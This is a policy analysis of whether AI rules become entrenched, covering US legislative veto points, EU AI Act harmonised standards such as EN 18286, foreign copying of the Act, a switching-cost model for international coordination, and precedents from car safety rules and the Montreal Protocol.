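Democrats cannot legislate alone. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the midterms, that they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need four Republicans. Trump also keeps the veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber. With those numbers, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

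Hashim nevertheless expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. The journalist Casey Newton is more wary. In Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), he compares the moment to the debate over social media after 2016. Congress never passed meaningful regulation, and judges and juries did most of the regulating.

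### No fixed path, or a stable gap

This history can be read as showing that American AI policy has no fixed path. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The administration that revoked it then attacked state laws, ordered model tests and forced a company to withdraw a product. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. A prediction in 2023 that early policy choices would soon become hard to change would have been wrong about most of the federal ones.

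The other reading is that the absence of a federal statute is the stable outcome. A bill has to get through committees, a House vote, 60 senators and the president, and a determined minority can stop it at several of these points. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). These obstacles have so far stopped both the people who want federal rules and the people who want to stop state rules.

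The second reading explains more because it also accounts for the reversals. Presidents keep undoing each other's AI policy because Congress has not put any of it into law. But if the lack of a federal law is stable, positive feedback is probably not the main cause. Few people have invested in that gap, and each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal one. The gap is more like Page's constraints, since the Constitution and the Senate's rules make it difficult to pass a large statute on any subject.

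It is also too early to call the gap permanent. Powerful chatbots have been popular for only four years, and for much of that time most members of Congress had no strong reason to act. Congress's failure to pass a bill that few people were pressing for is weak evidence about the effect of veto points.

### What Congress would have to pass

Congress would refute the second reading if it passed a law that put binding duties on AI companies and gave a federal body the power to enforce them, and if those duties took effect. The FRONTIER Act would qualify, even with floor preemption. A law that only gave CAISI a permanent legal basis would not, because it could leave companies' duties unchanged. Another narrow statute like the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, would not qualify either. A bare moratorium on state laws would show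 that Congress can act on AI, but it would block state rules without adding federal ones.

A law passed in the weeks after a catastrophic cyberattack would also be weaker evidence against the second reading than one passed in an ordinary session. The coming year will be a fairly good test because Democrats will have large majorities, some Republicans already support a bill, and the president has said that guardrails are acceptable. If Congress still hasn't passed a law by late 2027, when Leicht expects the presidential primaries to end the chance of passing one, lack of interest will no longer plausibly explain why.

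## Whether technical standards and foreign adoption make rules harder to change

Companies can use much the same safety framework in California and New York, which gives them a reason to want both states to keep their laws. AI rules could similarly gain defenders across national borders. Suppose a Seoul company sells hiring software at home and in Germany. It follows a European technical standard for the German version, then adopts the standard at home to avoid maintaining two versions. South Korea then copies the matching part of the AI Act. The company and Korean legislators have no vote in the EU, but if the EU later changes the standard, the company has to rework its product, and the legislators have to amend their own law or leave Korean firms with two sets of rules.

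Costs like these make a rule harder to change only if they matter to the people who can change it. Suppose a new standard would be worth €150 million to Europeans, and switching to it would cost European firms €100 million and foreign firms another €100 million. The total cost is higher than the benefit, but a legislator who counts only European gains and losses would still vote for the switch. To prevent that, foreign firms would have to lobby in Brussels or persuade their own governments to threaten trade measures.

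Foreign adoption of an EU law can make the copy harder to change without affecting the original, because the country that copied it may lose something if it later diverges. Under EU data protection law, personal data can flow freely to a country once the Commission has decided that the country protects it about as well as the EU does. Britain has such a decision, but it has an expiry date. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a think-tank report critical of EU digital rules, points out that the Commission could decline to renew it if British data policy moves too far from the EU's. That risk gives Britain a reason to leave its data law alone, but puts no similar pressure on the EU.

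### From a request to a harmonised standard

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but legislators left most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and a reply from the European Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describe how these come about:

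1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.
2. Experts write the drafts. Two of the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers, but they do not vote or write the text.
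3. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, and it is up to them to prove otherwise.
5. The European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

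A provider can use its own method instead of the standard, but it must then itself show that the method satisfies the Act, so most firms will probably prefer the standard.

In principle, a harmonised standard is easier to replace than a statute. The Commission can withdraw a citation without a vote in Parliament, and a committee can revise the standard without reopening the Act. But someone has to write the replacement, and writing standards for AI has been very slow.

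### One standard in 41 months

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and asked for the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. By October 2026 one standard was ready and the rest were still in development, according to a note from the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026).

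The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard applies to providers of AI systems in any sector. A maker of hiring software would use it to set up procedures for designing and testing its product and monitoring it after sale. The standard does not specify how accurate the software must be or how to test it for bias, which are matters for the standards still to come.

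Poor drafts caused part of the delay. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers providers of these models to the voluntary code of practice, which cannot give them the presumption of compliance that comes with following standards.

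The delay in writing technical standards has probably kept the high-risk rules easier to change. Firms that guess what the standards will require may have to redo the work, so many will have waited. Those firms have little to lose if legislators choose a different rule.

The missing standards also changed the law, but only its dates. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in a 2026 regulation, whose preamble lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Private standards bodies thus helped determine when the Act's main duties would begin. This could happen again. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the other standards by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the Annex III duties begin on 2 December. Even then,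 firms would have almost no time to apply them.

In Hall's terms, late standards have so far made the Act's settings less stable but have not changed its instruments. The Commission's response to the delay suggests that one instrument, the reliance on standards bodies, is quite hard to replace. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. After both deadlines had passed, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but was not planning to write common specifications, and that it was considering guidance to fill the gap.

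This may be a preference, since the Commission also praised the standards process for reflecting a consensus of industry and society. But writing standards in ten areas would presumably take far more people than the dozen or so who reviewed the drafts, and a network of European committees has done this kind of work since 1985. The older-law view explains this better than the view that early AI choices harden, because almost nobody had used an AI standard yet.

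### Who would defend the standards

A company that helps to write a standard can steer it towards what the company already does. The company then spends little on compliance, and a later change might cost it more than it would cost its competitors. Whether a few companies are in that position depends on who sits on the committee, and committee membership is difficult to find out.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee's experts, more than half came from civil society, public authorities and universities or were independent. Outsiders cannot check this result because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. A headcount also does not show who wrote the drafts. The Commission defended the secrecy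 of working documents partly by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it.

On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*). That would help anyone who later wants to change a standard, because they could see which firms had argued for its current form.

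### Standards that cross borders without a law

Some AI standards spread without any legislature adopting them. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar purpose. A company in Brazil or Japan can adopt either one.

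The EU could have built on ISO/IEC 42001. CEN can adopt international standards in full under an agreement with ISO, and the Commission says it prefers to use them where it can. But the Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act's requirement for quality management, because the two differed fundamentally in purpose and in what they meant by "risk". The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO's management standards generally start from an organisation's own objectives. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

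The EU developed its own standard even though ISO/IEC 42001 had existed for almost three years before the European one. This is only modest evidence against the idea that widespread use makes a standard hard to leave, because few companies can have been using the international standard when the EU made its choice. A company that has since paid for ISO certification has a reason to want the two standards to converge.

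NIST's framework is even easier to change. The agency can publish a new version without a vote, and a company that keeps using the old one breaks no law. The framework has spread partly because it requires so little, which also means few companies would lose much if NIST rewrote it. A rewrite would matter more if a statute referred to the framework. Colorado's original AI law offered a legal defence to firms that followed it, so NIST could have altered the defence by editing its own document.

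BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) presents EN 18286 as a British standard, although Britain has no AI Act for it to support. BSI, Britain's standards body, is still a member of CEN, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), an earlier draft, states that members must follow the organisation's rules on giving European standards national status. British companies can follow the standard to sell in the EU, but it gives them no presumption of compliance in Britain.

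A shared standard like EN 18286 is easier to change than a law that other countries have copied. When the committee revises the standard, its members can all move to the new text together, whereas five parliaments that had copied a provision of the AI Act would each have to pass their own amendment. Firms have to pay for the change in either case.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

The most widely quoted evidence that the EU AI Act is spreading comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that studies how companies use AI. Its analysis of 2,973 companies, released in July 2026, found that 47% of the firms citing the Act were headquartered outside the EU. That figure is the share of citing firms based abroad, not the share of foreign firms that follow the Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari) gives the percentages needed to work out the size of each group.

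| Group | Share of the group above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the analysis | – | 2,973 |
| Companies with a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Those that cite the AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Those with headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

About 3% of the companies were therefore foreign firms citing the Act. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), an earlier report on nearly the same set of companies, includes a regional breakdown in which at most 676 were from the EU. By this estimate, at least 16% of the EU firms cited the Act, compared with about 4% of the others. The report also gives a second figure, 28.7%, for the share of companies that follow some framework, but its breakdown by sector is much more consistent with 13%.

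The analysis is more useful for comparing the Act with other frameworks. Among companies that named a framework, 53% cited the AI Act, 12% NIST's framework and 10% the ISO/IEC standards. The foundation suggests that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it. Companies may also be more likely to name a law they have to obey.

The EU AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell AI systems in the EU, and to some whose systems produce output that people use there. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this extraterritorial reach from other kinds of "Brussels effect", such as foreign legislatures copying the Act. American companies make up 35% of the foreign firms that cite the Act, or about 34 companies, and more than half of these American companies are in information technology. Many of them probably sell in Europe, so their citations would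 be evidence of voluntary adoption only if they also applied the Act's rules to products they sell elsewhere.

Citing the Act is also much easier than complying with it. The foundation used a language model to extract information from companies' public documents, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the results. Companies could also correct or add to their own entries. This is a reasonable way to learn what companies disclose, but not how they build their products. Only 12.4% of the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Even among those most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

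The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, argues that global companies may find it too complex to run separate systems for different markets and so follow the Act everywhere. This is plausible for some products, but the article also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. A company that does this with AI could comply fully with the Act and have no reason to care how other countries regulate the rest of its business. A company that only mentions the Act in its annual report could remove the mention the next year at almost no cost.

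### The 2022 forecast

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, is the most detailed forecast of how the Act would spread. They tentatively concluded that parts of it would probably spread in two ways. Companies would sell EU-compliant products outside the EU (the de facto effect), and other governments would write similar laws (the de jure effect).

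The de facto effect depends on whether one version of a product is cheaper than two. Suppose maintaining a separate version for customers outside Europe would cost a company €3 million a year. The company would sell the European version everywhere if doing so cost it €2 million a year in lost sales, but would keep two versions if it cost €5 million. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to choose a single version more often when compliance affects an early stage of development, because they would otherwise have to maintain two separate products from then on. They thought this was likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less likely for credit scoring, because its markets are more regional.

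Nobody can test most of these predictions yet. The duties on software for managing workers begin in December 2027, and those on AI in medical devices in August 2028. Until then, a company has little reason to make a compliant version for Europe, let alone sell it elsewhere.

The de jure effect is easier to check. Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy the Act because those governments thought it was good, the EU promoted it in international negotiations, their companies already complied, or the EU offered trade benefits in return. They thought copying was most likely in countries that trade heavily with the EU, and more likely in China than in the United States. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* instead predicted that the Act would inspire other laws without becoming a worldwide standard.

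### Copied words and copied duties

A government can borrow the EU's vocabulary without imposing the same duties on companies. Only copied duties would give companies abroad much to lose if the rules changed. The following table separates borrowed vocabulary from copied duties.

| Country | Text | Resemblance to EU law | What it requires of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Language of risk and transparency | A risk review for "high-impact" systems; outside certification is optional |
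| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Little | No penalties for private firms; relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity |
| Vietnam | AI provisions in the 2025 data protection law | Principles from EU data protection law | Data protection duties that cover AI |
| Brazil | Bill that the Senate approved in late 2024 | Levels of risk | Nothing unless it becomes law; it went to the lower house in 2025 |
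| Canada | Bill from 2022 | Risk-based design | Nothing; the bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Peru | Two AI laws, with seventeen more bills | Much of the EU's design | Duties with weak supervision |

The gap between national and European rules can be large. In South Korea, the maximum fine under the national AI law is 30 million won, or about €21,000, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. The EU AI Act's limit for most violations by a large company is at least €15 million, roughly 700 times as much. A Korean provider that already complies with the AI Act would have little more to do under Korean law, but one that complies only with Korean law would still need to do most of the work of complying with the AI Act.

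Japan has borrowed even less. Its law relies on guidance and publicity, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. The EU's data protection law was the main influence in Vietnam. In *Global norms and regional innovation*, Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025) describe the spread of that law through South-East Asia as "selective translation". Governments there widely adopted rules on consent and individual rights but disagreed about data localisation and how to organise the regulator. Vietnam departed from the EU model by putting rules on AI into its data protection law. It passed a separate AI law in December 2025.

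CEPA concluded in 2025 that few countries were copying the AI Act. It found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and neither had passed one. It listed Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan among the countries that had chosen lighter rules. One reason it gave was that companies have to pay for documents and assessments before they can sell anything, which makes the Act unattractive to governments hoping to build an AI industry.

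There is contrary evidence, some of it in CEPA's own account. Peru has passed two laws that resemble the Act, and Norway is incorporating the Act itself into its domestic law. *Privacy Laws & Business* cites Chile as an example of a legislature following the Act to a significant extent. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, mentions that American lawyers saw the Act's influence in Colorado's AI law. CEPA also made its count less than a year after the Act entered into force, before most governments had had time to copy it.

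These examples still include few copied duties. Colorado replaced its law, one of the clearest American copies, before it took effect. Norway has much less choice than Korea or Chile because it participates in the EU's single market. The Brookings forecast therefore looks more accurate so far. But Siegmann and Anderljung could be right about companies, and governments may copy more once they can see how the high-risk rules work.

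The spread of the EU's data protection law may have made people too optimistic that other countries will copy the AI Act. A country that copied the data rules could hope for an official decision that let data flow to it freely, and ITIF cites research finding that countries with such decisions increased their digital trade by up to 14%. The AI Act offers governments no comparable reward. A foreign company selling a high-risk system in the EU must meet the Act's requirements whether or not its own country has a similar law. Almada adds that many countries might lack the experts to run a system like the EU's, and that legislators elsewhere might deliberately avoid following Brussels.

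Many laws share copied concepts such as "AI system" and "high risk", which could also make the rules harder to change. Almada warns of "regulatory monocultures", in which many laws rely on the same concepts and are vulnerable to the same changes in technology. If a shared definition stopped fitting new systems, each government might wait for the others to replace it first, and the definition could outlast its usefulness even though no company had spent much on it.

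### The cost of change so far

Foreign adoption has probably not yet made the AI Act noticeably harder to change. The EU amended the Act in 2026 while Norway was preparing to adopt it, and the main public accounts of the negotiations do not mention any country asking the EU to keep the old rules because it had copied them. Disability campaigners did describe diplomatic pressure, but it was for looser rules. By early December, only seven weeks had passed since the Official Journal cited the first AI standard, which is too little time for many companies to have built much around it.

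This could change after December 2027. Companies that sell hiring software in Europe will then need working procedures for quality management and human oversight, and some will find it cheaper to use the same procedures everywhere. If the other standards are ready by then, their content could become entrenched much faster than it has until now.

To find out whether standards and foreign adoption have made the EU AI Act harder to change, researchers could measure what it would cost companies to switch to a different standard. Counting the companies that cite the Act, or the countries whose laws mention risk, will not show this. For one product, such as hiring software, researchers could ask providers inside and outside the EU what they would have to spend or write off to move from EN 18286 to a specified alternative. They could ask in 2027, before the duties begin, and again two years later.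 They would also have to find out which version each provider sells outside the EU, because a company with a separate European version could change it without touching the rest of its business.

Even a large rise in costs abroad would make the Act harder to change only if foreign firms or governments used those costs to argue against a revision and the EU gave way. If the EU went ahead anyway, foreign companies would bear the higher costs.

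## When international coordination can still change national rules

If the EU revises the AI Act alone, foreign companies pay part of the cost without having had a vote. Governments that revise their rules together can each ask for something in return, such as easier access to the others' markets. The timing of the attempt heavily affects whether they can still agree.

### A model of switching

Suppose two countries have different rules for the same AI systems and are considering a common rule to replace both. Each government switches if

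*gT* > *s*,

where *g* is the yearly gain from the common rule, *T* is the number of years the government cares about, and *s* is its switching cost.

Coordination helps partly because companies no longer need two versions of a product, and partly because it closes loopholes. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold) gives the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it, and so avoided copyright liability in the EU even though Europeans could use the service. A company could avoid liability in the same way by choosing where to train an AI model.

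The cost of switching to a common rule grows as firms and agencies invest in the national rules. In an example with invented numbers, a common rule is worth 30 million a year to country A and 20 million a year to country B, and both governments look five years ahead. Switching would cost each country 50 million today and 30 million more for every year they wait.

| Date of the deal | Switching cost for each | Net gain for A | Net gain for B | Can they agree? |
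|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| After 1 year | 80 | 70 | 20 | Yes |
| After 2 years | 110 | 40 | −10 | Only if A pays B between 10 and 40 |
| After 3 years | 140 | 10 | −40 | No |
| After 3 years, following a shock | 140 | 160 | 60 | Yes |

The payment could be money or a trade concession. By the third year, B would lose more than A would gain, so no payment would satisfy both. If a serious accident then convinced both governments that the gap between their rules was dangerous, the yearly gain would double. They could then agree without any payment, although switching would be as expensive as before.

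The deal disappears only because switching costs grow quickly in the example. If costs stayed flat, the two countries could agree in ten years on the same terms as today. Costs can even fall for a while, such as when companies are about to replace their software anyway. A shock could also reduce the gain if it led each government to believe that national security requires a rule of its own.

### Shared terms before there is a law

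National rules are easiest to change before they become law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI through a list of techniques that included machine learning and ordinary statistical methods. The OECD had published a different definition in 2019, and it updated that definition in November 2023, a month before Parliament and the Council reached their deal on the Act. Legislators dropped the Commission's list and adopted wording close to the OECD's, which describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

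The OECD had no power to make the EU adopt its definition, but the definition was finished and many governments had already accepted it. No company had yet spent much on complying with the Commission's list.

A shared definition affects which systems a law can cover, but it leaves open what companies have to do. It can also be broader than regulators need. Lancieri and colleagues point out that the OECD definition is deliberately broad and includes simple rule-based systems, which are not regulators' main concern. The EU dealt with this by using the AI Act's preamble to exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. If another country adopted the same definition without that exclusion, its law would cover more software.

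China's general AI law is probably the most important opportunity of this kind, because the government has not published a draft. At a Beijing conference in July 2026, Wang Hongxiang of the China Law Society said that legal frameworks should keep track of international rules and their effects, according to China Daily's *China's AI governance plans hailed amid rising global regulatory challenges* (2026). The remark suggests that Chinese legal scholars have some interest in foreign models. But China already has an approval process and a lead regulator for AI, so adopting international terms in the new law would be much easier than adopting foreign procedures.

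### Codes that are still being written

After a law passes, officials and experts often still have to write the details. In October 2023 the G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct, which came out of the Hiroshima process that Japan had started that year. In it, they asked companies that develop advanced AI to test for risks, protect their models from theft and report what the models can and cannot do.

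The AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it organises the drafting of codes of practice. Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose models between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. The code addresses many of the same topics as the G7's code, including risk assessment, security and serious incidents, but in far more detail.

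The overlap between the G7 and EU codes is only modest evidence that the G7 changed European rules. The EU takes part in the G7's work, and many of the same companies commented on both codes, so the two might have been similar anyway. Despite the overlap, Meta refused to sign the EU code.

Reporting may be easier to coordinate. The OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima process at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025). If the AI Office accepted the same answers in its own forms, developers would save some work and neither side would have to change what it requires. The Office could do this years after the Act took effect, because revising a code or a form doesn't require a vote in Parliament.

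### Accepting each other's tests

Two countries that have already invested in different rules can keep them and accept each other's tests, an arrangement called mutual recognition. In a summary of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold list it with treaties and coordinated rulemaking as ways for governments to bridge their differences.

Mutual recognition can mean that a country lets a foreign laboratory test products against the country's own rules, or that it admits products that meet only the foreign rules. The second requires much more trust, because the country has to believe that the foreign rules protect people about as well as its own.

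In the invented example, suppose that accepting each other's tests would bring half the yearly gain but cost each country only 20 million. After three years, A would have a net gain of 55 million and B a net gain of 30 million, even though they can no longer agree on a common rule.

The AI Act lets a testing body outside the EU do the work of a notified body, checking products against EU rules, if its country has an agreement with the EU. Such an agreement would achieve little for hiring software, because providers assess their own products and there is no outside certificate to recognise. Accepting foreign tests could matter more for the most powerful models, which government institutes in the United States and Britain already test. The AI Office could accept an American test of a model's hacking abilities instead of repeating it, but it would then rely on CAISI, the US testing centre, which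 a future commerce secretary could presumably close.

Mutual recognition can work long after two systems have diverged, as it did for inspections of medicine factories. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections, but did not fully do so for almost two decades. They revised the agreement in 2017, and by July 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had finished checking the inspectorates of the EU's 28 member states and recognised them all. Inspectors on both sides were looking for much the same faults, which would not be true of two AI regulators if one checked for discrimination and the other for politically unwelcome content.

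### What happened with car safety rules

Car safety is a discouraging precedent for governments that hope to harmonise their AI rules later. In 1958 several European countries agreed, through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), to write common technical regulations for vehicles and accept each other's approvals. Under this system, an authority approves each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The US Congress created a separate system in 1966, and the first US standards applied to cars from 1968. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall.

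The two systems therefore differ in their instruments as well as their settings. They also test for different things. American rules, for example, include crash tests with unbelted dummies, which affects how manufacturers design airbags. A company that wants to sell the same model in Germany and the United States usually has to make two versions.

In 1998 governments tried to bring the systems closer with a second agreement, which the United States joined. It took effect in 2000 and lets countries write global technical regulations without giving up their own ways of approving cars. But every regulation needs consensus, and a country that votes for one only has to start its national procedure for considering it. Countries have adopted about two dozen regulations under this agreement, compared with more than 160 under the 1958 agreement.

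Headlights show how slowly international coordination can change national rules. Adaptive headlights dim part of the beam to avoid dazzling other drivers. Europeans had been able to buy cars with them for about a decade when the American regulator allowed them in 2022, and even then it required a different test from Europe's.

Trade negotiators have sometimes bypassed the technical committees. Under a trade agreement that took effect in 2012, South Korea accepted up to 25,000 cars a year from each American manufacturer if they met US safety standards, and the two governments later doubled that number. The US and EU systems of car standards had been separate for nearly sixty years when the two sides said in August 2025 that they intended to recognise each other's standards.

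Everyone involved wanted safer cars, and large manufacturers would have saved money with a single version. Harmonisation was still hard, and it could be harder for AI, where governments also disagree about the goals. However, besides switching costs, some domestic car manufacturers had a reason to keep different national rules, which protected them from imports. Changing a car's design also means changing tools and factories, while an AI provider may only have to change software and paperwork. The case supports early coordination, but it doesn't show that AI rules will become as hard to harmonise as car rules.

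### After a shock

Shocks can change what governments want from a rule. In 2026, alarm about AI models' hacking abilities led the Trump administration to shift from removing safety rules towards testing and restricting models.

In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could stop disputes from escalating.

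The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

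It is hard to tell how much the shock contributed to this. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, more than a year before that alarm. Trump and Xi were also negotiating about tariffs, drugs and Iran, and an AI agreement may have been an easy success to announce.

None of these agreements has yet changed a national rule for AI companies. The incident channel is the most likely to, because a government can share only the incidents it knows about. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, but Congress has not passed a general requirement to report them to the federal government. A working channel would give Congress another reason to pass one.

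Competition has continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right, since a government gives up little by making that promise if it did not plan to hand decisions about those operations to AI. Limits on how powerful AI models can be, or on who can buy chips, would require both countries to give up much more.

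### How the Montreal Protocol stayed changeable

The best precedent for a treaty that could keep up with new knowledge is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer. Two years earlier, British scientists had published evidence of severe ozone loss over Antarctica. The first version of the treaty only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century.

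The treaty made staying out costly. Its members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later stopped exporting them to those countries. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries for the extra costs of switching to other chemicals, much as country A could pay country B in the example. Every UN member state eventually joined.

Members can also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, if that majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect after six months. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, so members have new evidence to act on.

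They soon used this procedure. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

In Hall's terms, these adjustments change settings. Adding a new chemical is harder, because it requires an amendment that binds only countries that ratify it. Members still extended the treaty's purpose in 2016, when they agreed to cut HFCs, which had replaced CFCs. HFCs do little harm to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

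An AI treaty could copy the adjustment procedure, for example to update a computing threshold every year. The trade measures would be harder to copy. CFCs came from a small number of producers, and customs officers could inspect shipments. Advanced chips are similar in both respects, but people can send a finished AI model across a border in minutes. The politics of CFCs were also easier, because DuPont, the American company that produced the most CFCs, had come to support international limits and could expect to sell the substitutes. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let a majority of other countries set limits on its AI models.

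### Where AI coordination stands

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but exempts national security. For private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", so a government could join without changing much of what it requires from AI companies.

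The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. An independent panel of 40 scientists reviews the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss policy. Neither can make binding rules, but they might still affect national law as the OECD did, by giving legislators findings or terms that many countries already accept.

CERRE considers UN forums less influential in AI because private companies develop most of the technology and are not always in the talks. The OECD, the G7 process and the AI summits include companies, but usually fewer countries. CERRE also finds that Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore have a particular interest in harmonisation, since they can do little on their own about foreign developers and don't want to burden their smaller domestic developers.

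The summits have grown but have not produced binding rules. By GIGA's count, about 100 people from 30 countries attended the first one, in Britain in 2023, and over 1,000 from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit in 2025. In Paris, 62 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain, which GIGA says account for roughly 40% of global AI funding, refused. New Delhi hosted the next summit in 2026, and Geneva will host in 2027. CERRE notes that the theme has moved from safety to "action" and then "impact".

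China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Both give more weight to developing countries' access to AI than most Western proposals do.

In the most recent decision, on 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed only to hold two more years of talks on weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human control. They had already held talks for 13 years, and now aim to develop rules by 2028. The agreement leaves open whether those rules will be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

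The procedure made a weak result likely. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the 128 countries in the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. If each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only 28% of the time. A two-thirds majority would need 86 countries, and Geo News reports that more than that support binding rules.

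Voting would not solve the whole problem, because countries that lost the vote could refuse to join. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has well over 150 members, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Waiting would also make change harder. Campaigners quoted by ABC News want rules before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily, a concern that matches the growing switching costs in the model. Armies that have bought such weapons and trained soldiers to use them will have more to write off in 2028 than they do now.

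### Four possible outcomes

Lancieri and colleagues describe four ways in which competition between governments could end. The outcome depends mainly on how far apart governments' preferences are and how much companies save by selling the same product everywhere.

| Outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local systems | Differences are tolerable and adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection rules |
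| Harmonisation | Separate rules are expensive and governments can bridge their differences | Competition authorities' review of international mergers |
| One country's rules spread | One version is much cheaper and other governments don't object | Apple's worldwide move to USB-C chargers after an EU law |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China over its requirements |

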